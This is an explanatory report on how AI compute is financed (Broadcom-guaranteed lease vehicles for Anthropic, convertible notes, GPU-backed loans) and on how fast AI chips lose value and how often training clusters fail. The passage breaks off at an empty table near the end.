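Anthropic leases chips bought with money from outside investors. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, meant to support more than 20 GW of compute through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo led the first $35 billion of financing, with Blackstone, to pay for more than 1 GW of equipment for Anthropic at sites run with Fluidstack, a neocloud (Apollo, 2026). A separate vehicle bought the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of the debt.

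The second deal was larger, and the companies announced it on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new special-purpose vehicle borrows from the banks and Blackstone, buys Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment, and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the chips and the rent, and second-lien lenders get what is left. The first-lien debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Blackstone provides the committed part of the second-lien debt.

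Broadcom backs the value of the chips up to the amount of the first-lien debt. If Anthropic fails to meet its lease obligations, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the amount outstanding and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic* gives the same formula from Broadcom's presentation, but uses the value of the returned racks instead of the sale price.

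Suppose Anthropic stops paying with $50 billion outstanding, and the vehicle sells the chips for $15 billion. Broadcom's floor is 72.5% of $50 billion, or $36.25 billion. It pays the $21.25 billion needed to get from $15 billion to that floor. The lenders recover $36.25 billion and lose the other $13.75 billion. Other sale prices give the following results, leaving aside interest and selling costs:

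| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Lenders lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $36.25 billion | $13.75 billion |
| $15 billion | $21.25 billion | $13.75 billion |
| $36.25 billion | Nothing | $13.75 billion |
| $45 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
| $50 billion or more | Nothing | Nothing |

If the chips sell for less than the floor, the lenders lose 27.5% of the outstanding amount and Broadcom bears any further loss. The second-lien lenders take losses first. If 69% of the $50 billion were first-lien debt, a sale at or below the floor would leave those lenders fully repaid, with $34.5 billion, while the second-lien lenders would recover $1.75 billion of their $15.5 billion. The second-lien lenders therefore rely mainly on Anthropic continuing to pay, since the chips would protect them only if they sold for well above the floor.

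Broadcom expects its exposure to peak at $43 billion and then fall to zero as Anthropic makes its lease payments. The company's illustration shows a straight-line decline over five years. The peak is 72.5% of about $59 billion, so it already assumes the chips are worth nothing. Broadcom considers a claim unlikely and says it could reuse the equipment or lease it to someone else. Finding another lessee may be harder than it would be with Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk because fewer customers can use them.

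Together the two guarantees could reach $72 billion, although the first will probably have shrunk by the time the second peaks. Broadcom produced $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to August 2, 2026, and at that rate it could cover the maximum in about sixteen months. Moody's, another ratings agency, described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short period. Broadcom's guarantee covered 83% of the financing in June and about 68% in October, so lenders already have less protection.

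Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer this support to compete with Nvidia, which also helps large customers finance their purchases. The June deal angered Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who summoned Wall Street executives to California to arrange something bigger, according to Mint's *Wall Street pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia*. The financiers had not yet provided any money, according to the article's November headline.

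The October debt will probably change hands too. The banks plan to sell it to bond investors in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. Until then, they carry the risk that rising interest rates will reduce its value.

### Paying rent with notes

Broadcom has also agreed to accept convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares, instead of cash. Under an agreement effective March 31, 2026, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of these notes to Broadcom. Anthropic can use them only for the quarterly fees on its equipment lease and can never draw the money as cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The full amount would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease.

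The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent in notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is missing revenue conditions in the agreement carry 13% interest, which would bring the same debt to about $1.9 billion. In that case, Broadcom can also convert at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of debt converts into about $1.18 billion of shares at the expense of the other shareholders.

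So the notes get more expensive just when Anthropic is most likely to need them, and they may be unavailable in a crisis. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, another Reuters report, describes a prospectus warning that certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once while limiting Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

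A vehicle that owes money to banks cannot repay them with Anthropic's notes. Broadcom may name a financing partner for the notes, and presumably Broadcom or that partner would supply the cash and hold the notes in exchange. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing.

### SpaceX rents to a rival

SpaceX trains its own Grok models and also rents machines to Anthropic, a competitor. The companies signed their first contracts in May 2026 (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026). Under these contracts, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus capacity through May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June 2026. The 35 months at full price come to about $44 billion. Further deals by October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

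Either side can end the May agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm obligation under them at any moment is about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. Treating the full $120.5 billion as the same kind of promise as Amazon's $110 billion therefore overstates what Anthropic must pay.

SpaceX could take back the machines it rents to Anthropic with three months' notice, and the Colossus 1 site alone has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic would then have to look for a replacement in the same tight market that led it to rent from a rival. SpaceX would lose the rent, which probably gives it a reason to be patient.

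Even SpaceX, the developer that owned most of its machines, has begun to rent some from investors. In January 2026, before xAI became part of SpaceX, Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a vehicle that was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, to lease to xAI.

### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave, a neocloud, helped establish lending secured by AI chips. In August 2023 it announced a $2.3 billion loan, led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, with Nvidia chips as collateral. The same two firms led a $7.5 billion loan in May 2024.

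CoreWeave first signs a customer to a contract of several years. A subsidiary then borrows in stages to buy the chips and uses the customer's payments to cover interest and principal. The lenders have a claim on both the contract and the chips, but the loan depends heavily on the customer's credit. If the customer pays for the whole term, the loan shrinks as the chips age, and their resale value hardly matters. If the customer defaults early, the lenders are left with used chips to sell for whatever they can get.

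Unlike the Broadcom deals, these loans keep the chips and the debt inside the neocloud's own group, so CoreWeave's shareholders take losses before the lenders do. In the Anthropic vehicles, much of the lenders' protection comes from Broadcom's guarantee. Anthropic is also a CoreWeave customer, under a deal reported at $6.8 billion. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors found that deal in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. It also had to piece together the $35 billion Apollo vehicle from the filings of four other companies. An investor reading only Anthropic's accounts would miss much of how its machines are paid for.

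### OpenAI turns to leasing

OpenAI's plans looked more like ownership at first. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a planned joint company whose costs OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX would share. But under the plans for the American sites, Oracle and SoftBank would own the hardware and OpenAI would only use it.

Since then OpenAI has relied heavily on contracts for computing capacity. It agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and in November 2025 to buy $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. OpenAI can also use the Broadcom platform that financed Anthropic's chips. It is working with Broadcom on its own accelerator chip, called Jalapeno, so it may end up owning the design while renting the finished machines.

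Renting means OpenAI doesn't have to find tens of billions of dollars before a site opens, and a company with better credit can do the borrowing. In a slump, OpenAI would still owe the payments but would have no machines or buildings to sell. It is unclear how much it could avoid paying by cancelling. OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially and has postponed it until 2027, so the public has no exhibits showing its contracts, as it does for Anthropic.

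### Is the money going in circles?

Critics call much of this circular financing, in which suppliers give a developer money that it then spends on their products. For example, Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on their cloud services. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with capacity worth more than $20 billion, so AMD may be funding up to a quarter of its own sale. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. When Anthropic listed, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale.

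An arrangement like this can make demand look stronger than it is. The supplier records a sale, the developer records an investment, and both look more valuable even if no outside customer has paid for anything.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that money from suppliers and other investors has not been the main way it has paid for compute so far. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly twice its $8.95 billion compute bill. By June 30, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, about $9 billion less than it had raised.

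Anthropic also says that customers want more than it can supply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes its claim to have "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A company about to sell shares has an incentive to say this, but Anthropic's behaviour supports the claim. It limited free use and raised some prices when Claude Code, its programming tool, became popular. Oracle has also been able to renew contracts for four-year-old GPUs at a premium, which suggests that the shortage is real.

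A shortage of computing capacity in 2026 does not guarantee that customers will pay for machines that arrive in 2028. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, a little over 1% of what it has since committed to spend. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. To keep earning roughly two dollars for each dollar it spends on compute, as it did in the second quarter, it would need more than $200 billion a year, about three times its third-quarter pace.

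That could happen, since Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. But the company expects its growth to slow, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It has some time because about half of its commitments fall due after 2030, and it held $131.8 billion at the end of September, before it and its early shareholders sold $107.3 billion of stock.

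The stronger objection is that supplier guarantees can make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, as Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School noted. Broadcom is the clearest example. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Broadcom could owe money on its guarantees while holding notes that Anthropic could not repay and shares that had lost much of their value. It would also have lost the customer that accounts for about half of the 32 GW of compute it expects to sell through the start of 2028.

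## How fast do AI chips lose their value?

Broadcom's guarantees and CoreWeave's loans are much safer if used chips still fetch a good price several years from now. One investment firm thinks AI hardware loses its value in about three years, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects eight years or more. Part of the disagreement is over what a chip's "life" means. Its physical life lasts until it fails. Its accounting life, which companies call its useful life, is the number of years over which its owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Its economic life lasts until it earns less than it costs to run.

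AI chips usually still work when their owners retire them. Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that the chips still worked. At Delta, an American research cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of the A100 chips a year and 0.82% of the newer H100s, although the H100 rate is based on about two replaced cards. Faults interrupt training jobs far more often than they destroy a chip.

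BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* quotes an anonymous Google architect who gives a much shorter estimate of one to three years under heavy use. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are still fully in use. Vahdat is the better source because he spoke on the record about machines that Google still runs.

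### What the books assume

Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

Annual depreciation = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

If a company expects no resale value, depreciation on $10 billion of servers is $1.67 billion a year over six years, $2 billion over five or $3.33 billion over three. The total is the same in every case, so a longer life raises profits in the early years and lowers them later. Tax rules set their own depreciation schedules.

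The policies below come from company filings, some of them as reported in Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025), and from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which covers the neoclouds.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Last known change | Policy as of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Cut from six to five for some, January 2025 | December 2025 |
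| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six, July 2022 | June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Raised to six by 2023 | November 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised to 5.5, January 2025 | December 2025 |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five, June 2024 | November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | — | November 2025 |
| Lambda | Five years | — | November 2025 |
| Nebius | Four years | — | November 2025 |

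Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until 2020, when it moved to four. It extended this to five years in 2022 and six in 2024, reducing depreciation by $3.6 billion and $3.2 billion in the first year of each change, according to the filings in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In January 2025 Amazon went back to five years for some of its equipment, citing "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. That added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. Amazon had also booked a charge of about $920 million in late 2024, mostly for servers and network equipment it had decided to retire early.

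In the same month, Meta instead extended the estimated useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. This cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its profit by $2.59 billion, according to its annual report, as quoted by Hudson Labs. Clapham found it odd that Meta gained so much from six extra months when Amazon lost so little by shortening its equipment's life by a year. This is probably partly because Amazon made the change for only some of its equipment.

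In its annual report for the year to June, Microsoft (2026) kept the estimated useful life of its servers at two to six years. That range covers every kind of server and network equipment, so an investor cannot tell from it how long the company expects an accelerator to last. Microsoft extended the life of its data centre buildings from 15 years to 25 from July 1, 2026, the start of its next financial year, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. On $10 billion of buildings, that change lowers the yearly depreciation charge from $667 million to $400 million.

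American accounting rules give companies a lot of discretion over how they depreciate chips. *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (National Law Review, 2025) explains that a company may revise a chip's useful life when it has new evidence, and that the change does not count as correcting an error. A company may also choose any systematic and rational depreciation method, including one that records more of the expense in the early years.

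The rules require a write-down only when the cash a company expects from a group of assets, without discounting for time, falls below their book value. Suppose a company's servers have a book value of $6 billion, would sell for $4 billion and are expected to bring in $6.5 billion in cash over their remaining lives. The company records no loss. If it lowered its forecast to $5.5 billion, it would have to write the servers down to $4 billion, a $2 billion loss. Book values can therefore stay above market prices for years and then drop suddenly.

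### When running a chip stops paying

The economic life depends on the rent a chip can earn, the cost of running it and how fast the rent falls. If the rent starts at R dollars an hour and falls by a fraction d each year, it is R × (1 − d)^t after t years. The economic life T ends when the rent equals the running cost, c:

R × (1 − d)^T = c, so T = ln(c ÷ R) ÷ ln(1 − d)

Suppose a chip rents for $3.00 an hour at first and costs $0.60 an hour to run. If the rent falls 30% a year, it is $0.72 after four years and $0.50 after five, so it drops below the running cost after about 4.5 years. If the rent falls 20% a year, that takes about 7.2 years.

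Amazon first rented out Nvidia's A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 the chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli calculates that the price fell by an average of 18% a year and that the chip costs about $0.40 an hour to run, nearly all of it for space in a data centre. With those numbers, the formula gives an economic life of almost 12 years, longer than cloud providers have kept any of the older chips.

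One reason for the difference is that the formula leaves out better uses for the space and power. An operator who cannot get more electricity may replace a profitable old chip because a new one would earn more from the same supply. The real cost of keeping the old chip then includes the profit the new one would have made after paying for itself. This cost can rise quickly because each generation of chips does much more work per watt.

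Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that this race to replace hardware limits the economic life of AI chips to about three years, according to Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*. By his figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and was losing more than $4,400 a year by its fourth.

Brightman uses a stricter test, asking whether income covers running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. That is a reasonable way to judge a chip as an investment, but an owner who has already paid for the chip would keep it running as long as it brought in more than it cost to run. So a chip can fail Brightman's test in year four and still be worth keeping for several more years.

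### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages became the subject of *The Big Short*, estimated that the largest cloud companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He assumed that AI hardware lasts two to three years, rather than the four to six years over which the companies depreciate it.

Burry's total of $176 billion is plausible if the short life is right. A company that depreciates servers over six years when three would be correct understates depreciation by $1.67 billion a year for every $10 billion of servers. If companies buy servers evenly from 2026 to 2028, the 2026 servers are in use for an average of 2.5 years of that period, the 2027 servers for 1.5 years and the 2028 servers for half a year. For every $10 billion they spend on servers each year, the companies would then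 understate depreciation by a total of $7.5 billion by the end of 2028. To reach $176 billion, they would have to buy about $235 billion of servers a year, or less if servers from before 2026 count too. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect about $730 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, so if a third of that goes to servers, Burry's total is conservative on his own assumption.

With a five-year life, the same purchases would produce a gap of only about $35 billion, so the size of the gap depends largely on whether the chips last closer to three years or five.

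Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen chips stay in use that long. SiliconANGLE described how a chip could train new models for its first two years, answer users' requests in real time for the next two, and do less urgent batch work in years five and six. Training needs the fastest chips, but older ones can handle much of the other work. SiliconANGLE still expects cloud companies to settle on five years because new designs arrive so quickly. It discloses that many of the companies it writes about are its sponsors or clients.

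The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this reply. In August, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s, a chip from 2020, that runs until 2029. Oracle renewed contracts for four-year-old GPUs at higher prices. Huang went further at a conference in Berlin in October, saying that software updates had raised the real life of Nvidia's chips from about four years to eight or more, according to *Nvidia* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. He has a financial interest in this claim, because buyers will pay more for a chip if they expect it to earn income for eight years.

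In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Rajgopal, who teaches accounting at Columbia Business School, argues that old chips still working does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. A chip may still earn a little in its sixth year, but charging a sixth of its price to that year may give a misleading picture of the earlier years.

Zeoli estimated how uneven the income is. An H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time would have brought in the following after running costs:

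| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line depreciation | Front-loaded depreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $11,400 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $9,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $7,600 |
| 4 to 6, each (forecast) | about $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,700, falling to $1,900 |

The front-loaded method, called sum-of-years-digits, charges six twenty-firsts of the price in the first year, five twenty-firsts in the second and so on. Zeoli says no company in the industry uses it. The estimate leaves out interest and assumes that rents in the last three years will stay at their spring 2026 level.

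While companies buy more chips every year, most of their chips are young and earning well, so straight-line depreciation looks small beside the income. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows 50% a year and 40% when it stops growing. Profit margins would therefore shrink when growth slowed, even if every chip lasted six years. This is a better criticism of the accounts than Burry's, which depends on the companies being wrong about how long chips last.

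### What chips earn in 2026

Rents are the best evidence of a chip's economic life because they show what customers will pay for it at a given age. The longest series of H100 rents comes from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that collects prices from clouds and marketplaces and surveys contract prices.

| Period | H100 composite rent, per hour | One-year contracts, middle half of prices |
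| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | — | $2.10–2.70 |

The composite rent fell by 58% between late 2023 and July 2025, or nearly 40% a year. An owner depreciating the chips over six years would have written off only about 30% of their price by then. The composite then stopped falling, and it stood at $2.75 in mid-September 2026. By February 2026, providers had sold out of H100s to rent on demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in rents on one-year contracts and attributes it to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to new money raised by AI developers.

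According to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. One-year contract prices through April support his claim, but the composite was roughly flat.

These rents are hard to reconcile with a life of two or three years for the H100. If the rent fell again from $2.75 as fast as it did between 2023 and 2025, it would still cover a running cost of $0.40 an hour until late 2030, when a chip from late 2023 would be seven years old. The calculation ignores any better use the power could be put to, and $0.40 may be low for an H100, which draws more power than an A100.

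The evidence from resale prices is less consistent. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. That is slightly below their book value under a six-year schedule, which would be half the original price after three years. Barkr (2026), a broker's index of second-hand GPU prices, rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, after adjusting for the mix of models. New H100 servers cost about $40,555 per GPU in the median listing around September 2026, according to Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*, almost exactly what Zeoli assumes a buyer paid in 2023. These are asking prices, and few used AI chips change hands, so a shortage or a large seller could change them a lot.

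Prices for newer chips are harder to establish. Nvidia's H200 is an improved H100, and the B200 and B300 belong to its later Blackwell generation. *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026), a German article, compares the neocloud Nebius's list prices with its spot prices, which customers pay to rent spare machines that Nebius can take back at any time. The last column of the table uses EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) for the H100, the tracker Ornn for the H200, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) for the Blackwell chips.

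| Chip | Nebius spot price, 30 days to December 6, 2026 | Nebius list price | Other trackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $1.34 | $4.50 | $2.74 (October) |
| H200 | $1.56 | $5.40 | $6.53 (November) |
| B200 | $3.12 | $8.50 | $9.52 (November) |
| B300 | $6.03 | $9.50 | $10.85 (November) |

Spot prices are low partly because the customer can lose the machine at any moment, so they are a better guide to the lowest rental prices than to the average. The price a buyer assumes still makes a large difference to how quickly they recover the cost of a chip. At the median asking price, a B300 in a new server costs about $68,000. Rented out 70% of the time, it would bring in about $37,000 a year before running costs at Nebius's spot price, and $66,500 at the higher price. The buyer would recover the purchase price in nearly two years at the spot price, or in about a year at the higher one.

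The shortage may have started to ease. Contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many of these contracts, according to a SemiAnalysis post reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising a lot for large, well-connected groups. His company SpaceX rents chips out and wants to rent more. Nebius's spot price for the H100 touched its floor of $0.79 in early December, about twice Zeoli's running cost. If spare H100s stayed that cheap and contract prices followed, the economic life of older chips would be much shorter than the prices of early 2026 suggested.

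### Who takes the loss

When a company owns the chips it uses, as Meta does, its shareholders lose if the chips lose value quickly and gain if they last. Zuckerberg expects Meta to keep using its GPUs after it has written them off, when it will pay little more than the cost of running them. A company that rents chips pays rent for as long as it uses them, but it can stop using old ones when its contract ends.

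Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer must pay the agreed price even if market rents halve, so it carries the risk of the chips losing value until the contract ends. The cloud company then takes on that risk, because it needs a new customer for older machines. If it depreciates a chip over six years, a five-year contract leaves it with one year of uncertain rental income, while a one-year contract leaves it with five.

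SpaceX has shorter contracts and has already run into this problem. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen), which relies on SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic has decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. Musk had said shortly before that Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX. SpaceX was offering those chips to new customers at about $5 an hour each, and it had cut its Blackwell rates for smaller customers from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Each dollar off the hourly rate would reduce SpaceX's revenue by about $440 million a year if customers used all 50,000 chips constantly.

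Borrowing splits the loss between the owner and the lenders, and a guarantor such as Broadcom may take part of the lenders' share. A loan becomes dangerous when the borrower repays it more slowly than the chip loses value. Suppose a company buys a chip for $40,000, borrows $32,000 of that and repays the same amount of principal every year. If the chip's resale value falls 30% a year, an assumption for illustration, a five-year loan and an eight-year loan compare like this:

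| End of year | Chip would sell for | Still owed on a five-year loan | Still owed on an eight-year loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $28,000 | $25,600 | $28,000 |
| 2 | $19,600 | $19,200 | $24,000 |
| 3 | $13,720 | $12,800 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $9,604 | $6,400 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $6,723 | Nothing | $12,000 |

Selling the chip would raise enough to repay the five-year loan at the end of every year, though only just in the second. From the second year, a sale would no longer repay the eight-year loan, and by the fourth the lender would lose about $6,400. This shortfall does no harm while the customer keeps paying. But customers are most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and weak demand also lowers the price of used chips. A borrower who owes more than the chips are worth also has less reason to keep paying, and will struggle to refinance when the loan falls due.

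Lenders seem to know this. According to Zeoli, loans secured on GPUs usually run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does. That is shorter than the six years most cloud companies use in their accounts, and much shorter than the eight that Huang promises. A lender who offered eight-year loans based on Huang's figure would depend almost entirely on the customer's ability to pay.

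## What does it take to keep a training cluster running?

The replacement rates at Delta suggest that few accelerators fail permanently, but a bad cable or a memory error can halt thousands of healthy ones because most large training jobs are synchronous. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers spread the model and its training data over tens of thousands. In each step, every chip works on its own part and then exchanges gradients, the proposed corrections to the model, with the others. No chip can begin the next step until the exchange ends. If one drops out, the rest wait until the software times out, and then the whole job restarts from its last saved copy.

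The parts around a chip can stop it too. An H100 server typically holds eight GPUs along with processors, memory, network switches and cables. *HardwareDx*, a paper from Google (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026), counts more than 100 replaceable parts in each machine. A fault in any of them can take the whole machine out of service.

### The arithmetic of failure

If failures are independent and happen at a steady rate, more chips mean proportionally more failures:

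Time between failures of the job = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours, or almost six years, a job running on 100,000 of them stops about every half hour.

Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and the state of its training. Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. On average a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints, whatever the pattern of failures, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013). If S is the time a save takes, T the interval between saves and M the time between failures, then:

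Share of time lost ≈ S ÷ T + T ÷ (2 × M)

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the rule that Young published in 1974:

Best interval T = √(2 × S × M)

If saving takes one minute and a failure occurs every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is √60, or about 7.7 minutes. The job then loses roughly a quarter of its time, half to saving and half to repeating lost work. The table applies the same rule to smaller clusters, again assuming a one-minute save and 50,000 hours between failures for each chip.

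| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 77 minutes | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 24 minutes | 8% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 26% |

Developers do use this calculation. The team that trained Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, derived an equivalent formula and saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). That interval would be right if, for example, the job failed once a day and each save delayed training by 48 seconds.

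Young's rule leaves out the time it takes to restart. If a restart takes ten minutes and failures come every half hour, restarting takes up another third of the time, and the 100,000 chips do useful work for only about 40% of it. The rule also assumes that operators notice a fault at once. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) shows that the best interval between checkpoints is longer when they notice late.

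Many systems now pause training for only a few seconds and copy the checkpoint to storage in the background. The benefit is limited because a checkpoint can't be used until it is fully copied. If copying takes five minutes and a new copy starts as soon as the last one ends, each failure loses an average of 7.5 minutes of work. With a failure every half hour, a quarter of the training time is still lost. Very large jobs therefore need faster copies or a way to recover without restarting everything.

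### What breaks

The best public record is still *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's largest model of that year, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times in that period. Operators planned 47 of the stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Even so, the job spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) gives a similar breakdown for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

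| Cause of unexpected stop | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 72 | 155 |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links | Not listed | 122 |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 36 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 42 |
| Silent data corruption or numerical error | 6 | 37 |
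| Cooling and temperature sensors | 6 | 3 |
| Power supply | 3 | Not listed |
| All causes, including others | 419 | 678 |

Meta fixed specific GPU faults and removed malfunctioning chips sooner, so the first row shrank. Memory then became the main problem. A GPU can correct a single flipped bit in its memory, but two flipped bits in the same place usually crash the program. Many of the PCIe failures came from a firmware bug that locked storage drives into read-only mode.

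Estimates of how often network links fail vary widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU job would stop within half an hour if each link lasted five years. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a much lower failure rate in Alibaba's production network, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce one failure about every 13 hours.

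Power supplies and cooling rarely appear in these logs, but they still affect training. When tens of thousands of Llama 3 GPUs paused together to save a checkpoint, the site's power draw swung by tens of megawatts. Training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because GPUs slow down in the midday heat. *Green500* (2026) describes running a demanding benchmark 40 times on every server of a new H100 cluster. Several servers slowed sharply after two or three back-to-back runs, and the vendor traced the problem to defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the chip.

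A slow part can do more harm than a failed one because it triggers no alarm. Every chip in a training job waits for the slowest, so one overheating GPU can hold back thousands. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites research on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs in which slow hardware affected 59% of large training jobs, and those jobs took about 35% longer on average. Another study it cites attributed slowdowns mainly to how the software divided the work, so better hardware would prevent only some of them.

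Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, is harder still to find. Google estimated that it happened every week or two during training of its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta traced the 37 stops in the table to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. Meta now runs the same short training job repeatedly on suspect servers and looks for any whose results differ.

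### How often it breaks

Counting the GPU-hours between interruptions makes clusters of different sizes comparable, where a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The Llama 3 log gives about 51,000, close to the 50,000 in the arithmetic above. The other rows use figures from Salpekar and colleagues, Lablup, *TrainMover* (2024) for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model.

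| Job or cluster | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours between interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
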